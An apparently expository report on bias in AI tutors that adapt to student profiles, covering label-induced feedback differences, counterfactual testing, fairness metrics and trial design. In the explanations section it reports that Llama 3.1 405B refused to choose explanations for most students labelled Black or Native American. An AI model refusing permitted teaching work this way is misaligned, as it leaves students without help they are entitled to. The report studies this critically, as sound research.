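The prompt is the text that a language model receives before it replies. A tutor's prompt usually holds general instructions, the pupil's work and the conversation so far, and a profile adds a few sentences. For the invented pupil, the software might add "The student is an English language learner with a verbal score of 82." (The ETS design would add teaching instructions instead.)

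In *Learning Context Matters*, Hatchett, Basu Mallick and colleagues (2026) turned students' scores on a questionnaire about motivation and study habits into sentences. For each construct, they took the question most closely tied to it and had a language model reword it to match the student's score. A high test anxiety score, for example, became a statement that the learner often feels uneasy and upset during exams. Each sentence omits the score's standard error, so the tutor receives the same words whether or not the score was precise.

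GPT-5.2 then chose five teaching strategies from a list of 22 for each of 50 invented calculus students. Giving it a student's profile moved its choices closer to those of two expert instructors, but it neglected some characteristics that the instructors considered important and reacted to others they considered irrelevant. The instructors' choices are not a firm standard, because on average the two agreed on 2.13 of their five strategies, compared with about 1.1 if they had picked at random.

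A model may respond to a student's label rather than the student's work because it produces text that is likely to follow its prompt, given the text it learned from. If people who write about English learners mostly write about grammar, that label makes comments on grammar more likely, whatever the essay needs. *Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) cites research in which human teachers overpraised minority students and withheld criticism for fear of appearing racist. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) cites evidence that language models tend to portray disabled people as lacking independence. A label can lead a model to repeat such patterns instead of planning for the individual student.

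Models may also underuse real evidence. Adak and colleagues describe a study in which models showed limited sensitivity to student errors that should have changed their teaching.

### The counterfactual label test

Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews technology for children, asked Google Gemini and MagicSchool, a tool for teachers, to suggest ways of handling a disruptive student. According to Education Week (2025), it used the same prompts but alternated names associated with white and Black students. Privacy International's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* reports that the suggestions for white-coded names focused on calming the situation, while those for Black-coded names called for "immediate" responses. The companies said they couldn't recreate the findings. A teacher would have little chance of telling whether the tool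 is biased, because she sees one plan for one student, and that plan may look reasonable.

The counterfactual label test supplies the missing comparison. It gives a model identical student work, changes only the description of the student, and compares the replies. A careful version goes like this:

1. Collect several hundred pieces of real student work.
2. Write one prompt that doesn't describe the student, and copies of it that each add one sentence, such as "The student is an English language learner."
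3. Give the model every piece of work with every prompt.
4. Run the undescribed prompt a second time. Language models often reply differently to the same prompt, and the second run shows how much of the variation is chance.
5. Measure the replies, for example by counting comments on reasoning, and compare the labelled and unlabelled replies to each piece of work.
6. Ask teachers who can't see the labels which replies would help the student more.

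Since the work is identical, a consistent difference must come from the label. The sixth step is needed to establish whether that difference is harmful, because the first five can't.

### Marked Pedagogies

Tan and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this kind on writing feedback. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-3.3 70B and Llama-3.1 8B) played a middle school English teacher and each commented on the same 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders. Half the essays were about compulsory community service and half were about a landform on Mars that looks like a face. The prompt either did not describe the student or added one sentence about the student's achievement, language, disability, race, gender or motivation.

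To measure the differences, Tan and colleagues first listed the words that appeared significantly more often with each label than with its comparison. The comparison was an opposite label, such as "White" or "motivated", if there was one, and no label otherwise. They removed common words and words about the essay topic, kept the remaining words that stood out in more than one model, and took the top 20. The English-learner list includes "spelling", "vocabulary", "tense" and "apostrophe". Words that became rarer with that label include "evidence", "reasoning" and "counterargument".

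The concentration of a label's words in a piece of feedback is then

concentration = 100 × words on the label's list / all words counted

| Label in the prompt | Concentration without a label (%) | Rise with the label (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| English learner | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| Learning disability | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Low achievement | 10.6 | 2.4 |
| Unmotivated | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| Black | 1.0 | 1.9 |
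| Hispanic | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Asian | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Female | 6.1 | 0.6 |

The English-learner label raised the number of words from the list from about five to about nine per 100 counted words, an increase of 78%. The learning-disability label roughly doubled the frequency of words associated with it. Feedback with the learning-disability label used simpler vocabulary, offered more encouragement ("great", "let's") and more advice to write shorter sentences, and focused less on analysis and argument. Feedback for students labelled Hispanic often resembled feedback for English learners, even though the prompt hadn't mentioned their English.

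Labeling a student a high achiever cut the concentration of "low achievement" words in the models' feedback by 4.3 points, nearly twice as much as labeling a student a low achiever raised it. The feedback given to unlabeled students was already closer to what the models gave students labeled low achievers, so unlabeled students may also be missing something the models can provide.

Names alone had smaller and noisier effects. Names associated with Black students raised the concentration of words from the "Black" list, and names associated with nonwhite or non-male students modestly raised the concentration of words from the "learning disability" and "unmotivated" lists.

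This is good evidence that labels change feedback, but the sizes of the changes should be read with caution. Tan and colleagues chose each word list from the same feedback in which they then measured the rise in those words, so some rise was guaranteed. With 2,400 pieces of feedback per label, the exaggeration is probably small. The lists for race and gender also depended heavily on the essay topic, with only 24 to 38% of the words the same for both topics, compared with 63 to 72% for the other labels. The prompt asked for feedback that would "best address the student's needs", so ignoring the label would arguably have meant not following the prompt. No student revised an essay using the feedback, so the study can't show that anyone would have learned less.

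The four models are also old. Tan and colleagues argue that larger models alone won't solve the problem, and cite evidence of similar biases across several generations of models. That seems a reasonable assumption to start from, but a developer would still have to run the test on the model she plans to use.

### EduFair-Bench

*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested tutors over whole conversations, rather than on single replies such as essay feedback. The conversations covered 907 mathematics questions and 500 each in physics and chemistry. The five tutors were LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, TutorRL-7B, DeepSeek-R1-70B and GPT-5-mini, which was tested on only about 30% of the questions because of its cost. Another copy of LLaMA-3.1-8B played a struggling, unmotivated student who often asks for the answer.

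The tutor's prompt included one of nine descriptions: female or male, native-born or immigrant, English or another first language, and low, middle or high family income. In the main test, the simulated student's own prompt never changed. A separate AI judge then scored each tutor turn on five points:

- whether it identified the student's mistake
- whether it gave away the answer
- whether it broke the problem into steps
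- whether it left the student something specific to do
- whether it corrected her gently.

The judge's agreement with human annotators on 180 turns ranged from 0.79 to 1.00. Zhao and colleagues also measured simpler features, such as words per turn.

They compared two groups by taking the difference in the tutor's score on each question and ranking the differences by size. The effect size is

*r* = (ranks favouring group A − ranks favouring group B) / total of both

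An *r* of 0 means the differences balance out. An *r* of 0.10 means 55% of the ranked total favours one group and 45% the other. Zhao and colleagues treat 0.10 as the smallest effect that matters in practice.

First language and immigration produced the largest gaps, especially in physics. DeepSeek's *r* in physics, averaged over the five points and ignoring direction, was 0.28 for first language and 0.22 for immigration. LLaMA-3.1-8B, one of the smaller models, had the smallest gaps overall, so more capable tutors were not necessarily fairer.

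TutorRL is a version of Qwen2.5-7B that its developers trained further with rewards for good tutoring, which makes the two a useful pair. Averaging their published results over the three subjects gives:

| Label | Qwen2.5-7B | TutorRL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.120 | 0.093 |
| Family income | 0.140 | 0.078 |
| Immigration | 0.105 | 0.056 |
| First language | 0.088 | 0.153 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the training moved bias around rather than removing it. That is fair, though the average gap fell by about a sixth. The gap fell for three of the labels and rose for first language, in all three subjects. A developer who checked only gender and income would have thought the training had worked, and the invented pupil would have got a more biased tutor.

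How much of this is noise? Averages that ignore direction are above zero even for a perfectly fair tutor. With 500 questions, chance alone would give an *r* of at least 0.04 or so, and with GPT-5-mini's 150 questions in physics or chemistry, about 0.075. Zhao and colleagues also publish an interval for each tutor, subject and scoring point. For first language, 21 of the 75 intervals exclude zero, when chance would produce about four, so some of the differences are probably real. (The intervals themselves look odd. GPT-5-mini's are no wider than other tutors' for the same effect, although it had less than a third of the questions.)

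The direction of the differences also varies. TutorRL was better at identifying one language group's mistakes in mathematics and the other group's in chemistry and physics, whereas a simple stereotype about weak English should disadvantage the same group in every subject. The results suggest that tutors react erratically to labels more than they consistently disadvantage one group, but erratic reactions are still a poor basis for teaching.

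Names had less predictable effects here than in Tan and colleagues' study. LLaMA-3.1-8B hardly reacted to explicit labels, but in physics its average *r* reached 0.205 between students whose names suggested a different gender and ethnicity. The test used only four names (Michael, Jessica, Wei and Ji-Yoon), so something particular to one of them could explain the result. Wrong labels may also matter, since in a separate test that gave the simulated student a gender, gaps were larger in 11 of 15 comparisons when the tutor's prompt contradicted that gender.

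These findings depend on how closely a language model behaves like a struggling teenager. Real students may give up or ask for help at different points than the simulated student did. A real English learner would also write differently from a native speaker, but the simulated student wrote fluent English whatever the tutor's prompt said about its first language.

### Explanations and gendered feedback

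In *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024) gave models only a topic and a short description of a student, with no student work. The models either chose among ready-made explanations at different levels or wrote their own. Across nine models, labels for income and disability generally made the most difference, and labels for race and gender made the least. To explain exchange rates, GPT-4o used the example of swapping apples for oranges for a low-income student, but assumed that a high-income student might be involved in international business.

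The same label could have opposite effects depending on the task. GPT-4o gave disabled students harder texts than non-disabled students when it chose among existing news articles, but easier ones when it wrote explanations itself. Llama 3.1 405B declined to choose in over 90% of cases for students labelled Black or Native American, and in under 20% for everyone else. A refusal may be an attempt to avoid stereotyping, but it leaves the student without an explanation.

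Weissburg and colleagues acknowledge that their test resembled a first meeting, and that a tutor might correct itself as it gets more information about a student. Their bias scores are in standardised units, so they show which labels mattered most but not how many school grades apart the explanations were.

Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, studied whether feedback on 600 student essays varied with the writer's stated gender. They told six models that the writer was John at an all-boys school, Emily at an all-girls school, or Alex at a mixed one. They converted each reply into numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, then measured the distances between the groups' replies. They also ran 300 unchanged essays twice and found that chance variation was too small to explain their main results.

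Three models, GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o mini and Llama-3-8B, gave measurably different feedback for John and Emily. The two DeepSeek models and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no detectable difference, so models don't always react to a stated gender. But when Du and colleagues left out the writer's gender and changed male words in the essays to female ones, all six models gave different feedback. Changing female words to male ones had no clear effect.

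These distances may partly reflect harmless differences in wording. One essay about "Seagoing Cowboys" became an essay about "Seagoing Cowgirls", so feedback on it will naturally mention cowgirls, and a reply that greets Emily by name differs from one that greets John. Du and colleagues therefore also read samples of the feedback, and found more direct orders for girls and more optional suggestions for boys. However, in GPT-4o mini's feedback, their score for language that supports a student's independence was only slightly higher for boys (28.0) than for girls (27.1), and was lowest for students of unstated gender (25.5).

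### Telling support from lowered expectations

A good tutor takes account of its students, so its replies to them should sometimes differ. But people with the same label don't all want the same thing. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026) compared advice from six models with and without a statement that the user was autistic. Autistic participants found the advice supportive in some contexts and infantilising or stereotyped in others.

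A practical test is whether the label changed the help or the goal. Suppose the pupil has to explain why ice floats, and writes "Ice float because is more light than water." Without a label, the tutor asks her to compare equal volumes of ice and water. With the label, it might reply in several ways:

| Reply with the English-learner label | Has the goal changed? |
|---|---|
| Asks the same question and explains the word "volume" | No, this is support |
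| Asks the same question and also corrects "float" to "floats" | No, though she has more to read |
| Praises her and corrects only the grammar | Yes, she no longer has to explain anything |
| Explains density in simple words and moves on | Yes, the tutor has done the thinking |

Applying this test requires counts as well as percentages. Suppose unlabelled feedback on an essay has four comments on the argument and one on grammar. If the label adds three grammar comments, grammar's share rises from 20% to 50%, but the pupil still gets all four comments on her argument. If it also removes three of those four, she loses most of the useful feedback. The word measures in Tan and colleagues' study are shares, so they can't reliably distinguish the two cases. The study's sample comments and word lists suggest that some students lost substantive feedback, but counting the comments on argument in each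 reply would be better evidence.

A reply that keeps the goal the same may still not help. Eight comments may be too many for a ten-year-old, and a beginner may sometimes need an easier task first. Finding out which kind of reply helps more requires an experiment that randomly assigns pupils to one kind or the other and later tests them without help.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to leave labels out of the prompt. In Tan and colleagues' study, the effect of a stated label was often about ten times that of the writer's real characteristics, so omitting it would have removed most of the bias they measured. Some bias would remain because models also respond to names and to clues in the writing. Software can replace names before the text reaches the model, but it can't hide how well a pupil writes English without changing her work. Omitting the label can also make the teaching worse,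 because a tutor that isn't told a pupil is learning English may not explain a word like "volume".

A developer can avoid much of that harm by replacing the label with evidence about a specific skill, such as "She confused 'mass' and 'volume' twice today." This evidence identifies something the tutor can teach, and a later answer can show that it is out of date. But Adak and colleagues describe limited sensitivity to errors, so the model may not use the evidence. The developer can check by reversing the counterfactual test, changing the pupil's mistakes while keeping her description the same. A good tutor should change its teaching a lot in response to different mistakes, but very little if only the label is different.

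Another option is to give the tutor teaching instructions. Gupta and Buryi (2026) tested this in *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are newer than most of the models above. They asked the models for advice on topics such as planning, distress and how to seem more "normal", and scored the replies from 0 to 4 on how much they encouraged users to hide traits such as autism.

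| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| No profile | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Profile only | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Profile and instructions | 0.31 | 0.50 |

The profile alone made almost no difference, while the instructions reduced the harmful advice by 36 to 44%. Because the instructions explicitly banned such advice, the result mainly shows that the models partly followed the ban. The study wasn't about tutoring, but it supports the view that developers should state what they want rather than rely on a model to infer it from a diagnosis.

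Instructions also let other people inspect the teaching decision. Adak and colleagues describe a design that separates the evidence about a student, the teaching decision and the wording of the feedback, so that a reviewer can see where a mistake arose. But an instruction can itself contain the stereotype. "Use short sentences and avoid difficult ideas" would lower expectations more reliably than any label. Instructions can also lose their effect in a long conversation. Adak and colleagues cite work in which tutors told to stay at one level of language gradually drifted away from it, so the software may need to repeat the instructions.

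Finally, reviewers can check the tutor's replies for bias. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* advises teachers to look for bias in everything these tools produce, and to avoid using them to write special-education or behaviour plans. Checking single replies will miss much of the bias described here, because a comment about spelling looks harmless unless the reader knows that other pupils got a comment about evidence. Reviewers need pairs of replies, one generated with the student label and one without. Software could generate the second reply for a sample of conversations and flag cases where the reply generated with the label has fewer comments on reasoning. An AI judge could do some of this, but the one in EduFair-Bench sometimes gave a tutor credit for asking a question that the tutor then answered itself.

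The remedies work best together. For the invented pupil, the developer could replace "English language learner, verbal score 82" with "Explain scientific words when they first appear. Keep the question as hard as it is for everyone else. Comment on her reasoning before her grammar." The tutor could follow all three instructions without a verbal score, and the first would probably help some of her classmates too.

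## What evidence is needed before a profile controls instruction

A developer who wants to use the rule "verbal score below 85, so simplify the text" has to justify each step of the argument behind it. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) argues that more ambitious claims need more support. This rule is ambitious because it depends on inferring from a child's answers that simpler text will help her learn.

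### The argument for simplifying the text

| Claim | Study that would test it | Result that should stop deployment |
|---|---|---|
| The software marks answers correctly | Two people mark a sample of answers from each language group | Marking errors lower any group's average score by more than 2 points |
| A pupil would get a similar score on another day | Retest several hundred pupils within two weeks | More than a third of pupils below 85 score 85 or above the second time |
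| The score means the same in every group | Invariance tests, plus an outside check such as a test in the home language | Any group scores more than 3 points too low |
| Pupils below 85 struggle with real lesson texts | Give everyone the full text and see who struggles | In any group, fewer than 40% of pupils below 85 struggle |
| The tutor simplifies the language and keeps the ideas | Teachers compare the two versions; counterfactual label tests | The simpler version drops what the lesson is meant to teach |
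| Pupils below 85 learn more from simplified text | A randomised trial with a later test taken without the tutor | No gain over the full text with a glossary |
| The gain holds in every group | The same trial, analysed by group | A likely loss in any group |

The limits are examples. The 40% comes from the earlier invented effects, a gain of 0.15 standard deviations for pupils who need simplified text and a loss of 0.10 for those who don't. The limit of a third is strict, because random error alone can exceed it. With a reliability of 0.90, about 27% of pupils who score below 85 would score 85 or above on a retest, and with 0.80 about 38% would. A developer should set her own limits before she sees any data, because after a year's work a weak result can look good enough.

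It makes sense to run the early studies before the trial because the trial tests every step at once. If it showed no benefit, the developer wouldn't know whether to fix the speech recogniser, the cut-off or the simplified texts. A trial will also include few pupils from small groups, and for them an audit of the marking may be the only solid evidence available. The early studies also cost less, and they give the developer a chance to drop a bad rule before anyone recruits schools.

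The Center for Assessment's *Advancing Contemporary Validity Theory and Practice* describes how Steve Ferrara and his colleagues at Cognia, an American education organisation, end their technical documentation with a "validity scorecard", which summarises how well the evidence supports each use of a test. When the evidence goes against a claim, developers and users should quickly look for ways to improve the system, and in rare cases start again. A school buying a tutor could reasonably ask for a scorecard with a row for each claim above, so that it can see which claims lack evidence.

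### Matching the evidence to the stakes

If a pupil doesn't need a hint and can close it, it takes only a few seconds of her time. Before showing such hints, it may be enough to check the marking in each group and see whether pupils who open them do better on the next question. Placing a pupil in an easier reading group for a semester changes what she learns, and she can't undo it herself, so that decision needs evidence for every row of the table, a second test and a teacher's agreement.

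The same score of 82 triggers the text rule in every lesson, so over a term of 60 lessons the rule amounts to placing the student in an easier class, without the meeting at which a parent might object. Its stakes are therefore higher than a hint's, even though it changes only one text at a time. The developer can lower them by making the score expire after a few weeks and by adding a button that shows the original text, though a ten-year-old may not press it. Without these changes, the rule should meet the same standard of evidence as a placement.

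### Predicting equally well for every group

To find out whether pupils who score below 85 struggle with the full texts, the developer has to temporarily switch off the rule that simplifies their reading. Otherwise, nobody can see how they would have managed without it. In a silent run, the software records whose texts it would have simplified, but every pupil reads the full text and takes the same comprehension test at the end of term.

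The classic check on the results comes from the American psychologist Anne Cleary, who in 1968 defined a fair test as one that predicts a later result in the same way for each group. Researchers fit

later score = *a* + *b* × verbal score + *g* × group + *h* × verbal score × group

where "group" is 1 for second-language pupils and 0 for everyone else. If *g* is not zero, one group's line is higher than the other's. If *h* is not zero, the lines have different slopes. A test passes when both are zero and the predictions are equally precise in both groups.

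Suppose each extra point on the verbal test predicts 0.6 more points on the later test, and second-language pupils score five points too low on the verbal test. The invented pupil scored 82 but should have scored 87. She therefore does as well on the later test as a first-language pupil who scored 87, which is 3 points better than a score of 82 predicts, so *g* in the equation is 3. The verbal test underpredicts her group's later scores, and a tutor that relied on it would simplify text for pupils who didn't need it.

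Cleary's test can also mislead. If second-language pupils really do average eight points lower, and the verbal test has a reliability of 0.90, random error alone puts their line about half a point below the other one. (Among pupils who score 82, those from the higher-scoring group are more likely to have scored below their true level.) This error pushes *g* in the opposite direction from the bias, so it can hide part of the bias. A biased outcome test is a more serious problem. If the end-of-term comprehension test scores second-language pupils 3 points too low, perhaps because of how it words its questions, the two lines coincide and a biased verbal test passes. The outcome test therefore needs the same scrutiny as the verbal test.

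Even a test that predicts accurately doesn't show which of two texts a student should get. When a test assigns people to different treatments, the AERA, APA and NCME *Standards* call for evidence, where feasible, that the treatments' outcomes differ.

### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

A rule that flags pupils for simplified text can make two errors. A false positive is a pupil who gets the simplified text although she could cope with the full one, and a false negative is a pupil who struggles but doesn't get the simplified text. In general, a developer can't meet two requirements that both seem fair: equal error rates in every group, and calibration, which means that pupils with the same result have the same chance of struggling whichever group they belong to.

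Suppose a test has two possible results, low and high, and 60% of pupils with a low result struggle with the full text, compared with 10% of those with a high result. These figures are the same for first-language and second-language pupils, so the test is calibrated for both groups. But overall, 20% of first-language pupils struggle, compared with 40% of second-language pupils.

| Per 1,000 pupils | First-language | Second-language |
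|---|---|---|
| Low result, struggle | 120 | 360 |
| Low result, cope (false positives) | 80 | 240 |
| High result, struggle (false negatives) | 80 | 40 |
| High result, cope | 720 | 360 |
| False positive rate, among pupils who cope | 80 / 800 = 10% | 240 / 600 = 40% |
| False negative rate, among pupils who struggle | 80 / 200 = 40% | 40 / 400 = 10% |

A second-language pupil who reads well enough not to need simplified text is four times as likely as her classmate to get it, even though the test treats pupils with the same result the same way.

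A better choice of numbers wouldn't remove the conflict, as *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proved. Take a group of *N* pupils, of whom *μ* struggle. If the predicted probabilities are calibrated, they add up to *μ*. Now require the pupils who struggle to have the same average prediction, *γ*, in both groups. Their predictions add up to *γμ*, which leaves (1 − *γ*)*μ* to share among the *N* − *μ* pupils who cope. Their average prediction is

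(1 − *γ*) × *μ* / (*N* − *μ*)

For this average to match across groups as well, *μ* / (*N* − *μ*) must be the same in each group, which means that the same share of each group struggles. The only exception is when *γ* equals 1, which means that the test never makes a mistake.

*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) partially solves this problem by keeping the score calibrated and equalising the error rates in the decisions based on it. It does this for COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The method works, but it would add many errors in the example above. Because the score has only two possible results, the tutor would have to leave the text unchanged for a random 23% of the second-language pupils with low results, and simplify it for a random 23% of the first-language pupils with high results. Every error rate would then be 31%, but the total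 number of errors would rise from 440 to about 615. A finer score with a different cut-off for each group would add fewer errors, though it would still treat two children with the same score differently.

For this rule, calibration matters more than equal error rates. With the invented effects of +0.15 and −0.10, pupils with low results gain an average of 0.05 standard deviations in both groups (0.6 × 0.15 − 0.4 × 0.10). Equalising the error rates would turn the first-language pupils' total gain into a small loss, because most of the pupils this would add don't need simplified text.

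The error rates still show which pupils lose out from the mistakes. Among the 1,000 second-language pupils, the 240 false positives together lose four times as much learning as the 40 false negatives. Among first-language pupils, the false negatives lose more. False positives are also harder to spot, because a child who copes easily with an easy text seems to be doing well, whereas a child who can't follow her lesson gets things wrong.

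More information would help these pupils more than any trade-off between the two criteria. Suppose the tutor gave every pupil with a low result one full text before simplifying anything, and this check cleared 80% of those who cope and 10% of those who struggle. The false positive rates would fall from 10% and 40% to 2% and 8%, and total errors would fall from 440 to 232. However, the rule would miss 48 more pupils who struggle, 36 of them second-language, so the tutor should keep checking.

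### Small groups, overlapping groups and missing data

The Buros Center for Testing, an American organisation that evaluates tests, advises users to ask whether each subgroup has enough examinees to support the statements made about it. In a school with 50 second-language pupils, about 30 would cope with the full text. If the rule wrongly flagged 12 of those 30, the false positive rate would be 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 25 to 58%. Narrowing the interval to five points either side would require about 370 pupils who cope, or roughly 600 second-language pupils in all.

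Groups also overlap, and a rule can pass for each characteristic separately while failing for a combination. Suppose the false positive rate is 40% for second-language girls and first-language boys, and 20% for second-language boys and first-language girls. If the four groups are the same size, girls, boys, first-language pupils and second-language pupils all average 30%. Checking every combination can leave only a handful of children in each group. Statisticians often respond with partial pooling, which pulls a small group's estimate towards the overall average. This makes the estimates more stable, but it also makes a small group with a high error rate look closer to average. Developers can pool data across schools instead. Where that still leaves too few pupils, they should mark the result "unknown" on the scorecard, and the tutor shouldn't apply the rule to that group without a teacher.

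Many tutors have no record of which group a pupil belongs to. In the Eedi records described earlier, 71% of pupils had no recorded economic status. Guessing the group from names or postcodes makes the groups' error rates look more alike than they are. For example, two groups of equal size might have actual false positive rates of 10% and 40%. If the guess is wrong for a fifth of each group, the measured rates are 16% and 34%, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 18. Leaving out pupils with no record is no safer, because families who have just arrived may be the least likely to fill in the form. It is better to recruit a study sample of pupils whose parents agree to give the information, and to keep that information out of the live tutor. For language, the developer can also measure comprehension directly.

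### A trial with the profile switched on or off

In the decisive trial, every pupil uses the same tutor and takes the same verbal test. The software identifies pupils who score below 85 but adapts its teaching to that score for only half of them, chosen at random. The other half get the full text with a glossary. Some weeks after the last lesson, all pupils read an ordinary science text and answer questions on it without the tutor. The markers don't know which version each pupil had.

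The final test has to be unaided because help can raise performance while reducing learning. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) cites a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 secondary-school mathematics students, in which those with unguided access to AI did much better during practice but worse on an unaided exam in the same session. Similarly, pupils given simplified text will answer more questions correctly during the lesson because the text is easier, so a developer who counted those answers would find a benefit even if nobody had learned anything.

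*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest so far to providing this evidence. Students at ten high schools in Taipei took a five-month Python course with the same videos and the same chatbot. Half worked through practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the others, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem using an estimate of what they knew, based partly on their chatbot conversations and code edits. On a written exam with no devices, the adaptive group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher.

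This is good evidence that a profile of current knowledge can improve learning, with two reservations. The main analysis covers 770 students and leaves out 154 in their final year, for whom the algorithm started a month late. With them included, the effect falls to about 0.11 and is no longer statistically significant. The adaptive group also got somewhat harder problems and spent more time on them, so part of the gain may come from harder work that would have helped everyone. Chung and colleagues argue against this using pilot data, but their analysis included only 28 students. A third group, in which each student received another student's sequence of problems, would have tested this explanation directly.

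### How many pupils the trial needs

Trials usually aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. With two equal arms and an effect of *d* standard deviations, the total number of pupils is

*N* = 4 × (2.8 / *d*)²

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5% significance test, and 0.84, for 80% power. Detecting an effect of 0.2 requires 784 pupils, and detecting half that effect requires four times as many. Detecting a *difference* of *d* between the effects in two groups requires *N* / [*q*(1 − *q*)] pupils, where *q* is one group's share of the pupils.

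| Question about the rule | Pupils to randomise | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does simplified text change learning by 0.2 for pupils below 85? | Only those below 85 | 784 |
| Does its effect differ by 0.2 between first- and second-language pupils below 85, if half are in each group? | Only those below 85 | About 3,100 |
| Does its effect differ by 0.2 between pupils below 85 (16%) and the rest? | Everyone | About 5,800 |

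The first row counts only pupils whose lessons the rule would change, and finding 784 of them means testing about 4,900. If the developer compared all pupils instead, 84% would get the same text whether the profile was on or off. An effect of 0.2 on the other 16% would average only 0.032 across all pupils, so the trial would need about 31,000 pupils. A profile that changes every pupil's lessons doesn't have this problem.

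Only the third row tests whether the tutor needs a verbal score at all. For that test, the trial must also give simplified text to some pupils who score above 85, which is easier to justify for one short unit than for a year.

Chung and colleagues' results show how easily a trial of the first size can mislead about groups. The adaptive sequence raised beginners' scores by 0.215, a significant effect, and those of students who already knew some Python by 0.008. The estimated difference between the groups was 0.249, with a p-value of 0.066, so chance remains a plausible explanation and the trial doesn't establish that the sequence works only for beginners. Given the standard error of that estimate, the trial had 80% power only for differences of about 0.38 or more. A developer testing the text rule may do better to ask whether second-language pupils below 85 gain at all, instead of whether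 they gain as much as others. If the true gain is 0.2, answering that question takes 784 of these pupils.

Most earlier trials were even smaller. Chung and colleagues list 31 comparisons of adaptive teaching with an alternative; 21 had fewer than 784 participants, and 14 of those had fewer than 200. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, reports an exploratory trial with 165 students in which human tutors checked every message the AI drafted. Students who received these messages did at least as well as those who chatted with human tutors. With two equal arms, a trial of 165 students has 80% power only for effects of about 0.44 standard deviations or more, so it can't rule out a moderate difference.

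All these numbers assume that pupils' results are independent, but children in one class share a teacher. If the trial assigns whole classes of 25, and differences between classes account for 15% of the variation in scores, the number needed for an average effect grows by a factor of

1 + (25 − 1) × 0.15 = 4.6

so 784 becomes about 3,600 pupils, or 145 classes. Differences between groups suffer less when each class contains both groups, because whatever the pupils in a class share largely cancels out. If the groups sit in separate classes, nothing cancels and 5,800 becomes about 27,000. Software can avoid most of this by giving two children in the same room different versions. Chung and colleagues assigned students individually, and allowing for schools raised their standard error only from 0.067 to 0.069. A test before the trial also helps. If it explains half the variation in final scores,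 it halves the number of pupils needed.

### Is this too much for a low-stakes tool?

Developers can fairly object that a trial with 5,800 pupils costs more than many of them earn, and that they will have replaced the language model by the time it ends. Requiring such a trial for every hint would also favour large companies and delay tools that help children.

The objection is right about hints, which need only a much smaller experiment. The tutor can try both versions of a lesson with each pupil. Suppose each child studies 20 short topics, half with simplified text and half with full text in random order, and takes a brief unaided quiz the next day. If half the variation in quiz scores is between pupils, about 20 pupils are enough to detect an average effect of 0.2 standard deviations. Detecting a 0.2 difference in that effect between the 16% of pupils below the cut-off and the rest takes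 about 150 pupils, compared with 5,800 if each pupil gets only one version. These figures assume that the text affects everyone in a group alike, so a real study should be a few times larger. Such studies don't need a university to run them. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes practitioner-led randomised trials of Medly, an AI tutor that helps pupils practise written answers for GCSE science exams, which are taken at 16 in England.

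The short experiment can't detect slow harm. A child who reads simplified texts all year may miss hundreds of words, and a quiz the next morning won't show it. That is the main danger of the text rule, so a developer who wants to apply it all year needs the longer trial, which is more feasible than it sounds. The study of Bayesian knowledge tracing by Zambrano and colleagues used records from 5,856 pupils in one American district, and a tutor already in use there could have randomised them with a few lines of code, given the school's and parents' consent. Because the trial tests a teaching decision, its result probably still holds after a change of language model if the new model marks answers and simplifies texts as the old one did, which the cheaper studies can check.

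A developer who can't afford the trial can also give every pupil the full text with a glossary. She would still have to show that the glossary helps, but not that an 82 means the same thing for every child.

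## Why profile errors persist, and how to monitor for them

A rule can pass its trial and still misjudge many pupils, because a trial measures average effects. Those mistakes can persist even though a tutor collects hundreds of answers a term, because the tutor also uses its estimate of a pupil to choose her questions, and some questions reveal very little about her.

### How easy work protects a low estimate

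Under the Rasch model, a question gives the most information about a pupil's ability, 0.25, when its difficulty matches that ability. If the question is three logits (the model's unit of ability and difficulty) too easy, she has about a 95% chance of answering correctly, and the information falls to 0.045. To reduce the standard error of her ability estimate to half a logit, the tutor therefore needs 16 matched questions or about 89 easy ones, roughly 5.5 times as many.

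Suppose the tutor's estimate of a pupil is one unit too low, and it sets questions two units below its estimate so that pupils usually succeed. The loop then runs like this:

1. The tutor expects her to get 88% of the questions right.
2. The questions are really three units too easy for her, so she gets 95% right.
3. Over 20 questions she gives about 19 correct answers when the tutor expected 17 or 18, a difference that could easily be luck.
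4. The estimate hardly moves, and the next questions are just as easy.

If the tutor matched question difficulty to its estimate of the pupil's ability, it would predict 10 correct answers out of 20, the pupil would get about 15, and the estimate would soon rise. Adaptive questioning therefore doesn't cause the loop by itself. The loop occurs only if the tutor sets work well below its estimate or never revises the estimate. The text rule never revises it. The invented pupil's score of 82 comes from a single test, and the tutor keeps simplifying her science texts however well she does on them.

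Choosing a teaching method by its results can create a similar trap. Suppose a tutor tries each version of a text once, then uses whichever has the higher pass rate on a quiz. If the pupil passes with the simplified text and fails with the full one, perhaps because she was tired, the full text's pass rate is 0. The simplified text's rate will always stay above 0, so the tutor never offers her the full text again. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) shows that many such procedures produce estimates that are too low on average. This happens because they keep using options they have overestimated, which soon corrects those estimates, but rarely retry options they have underestimated.

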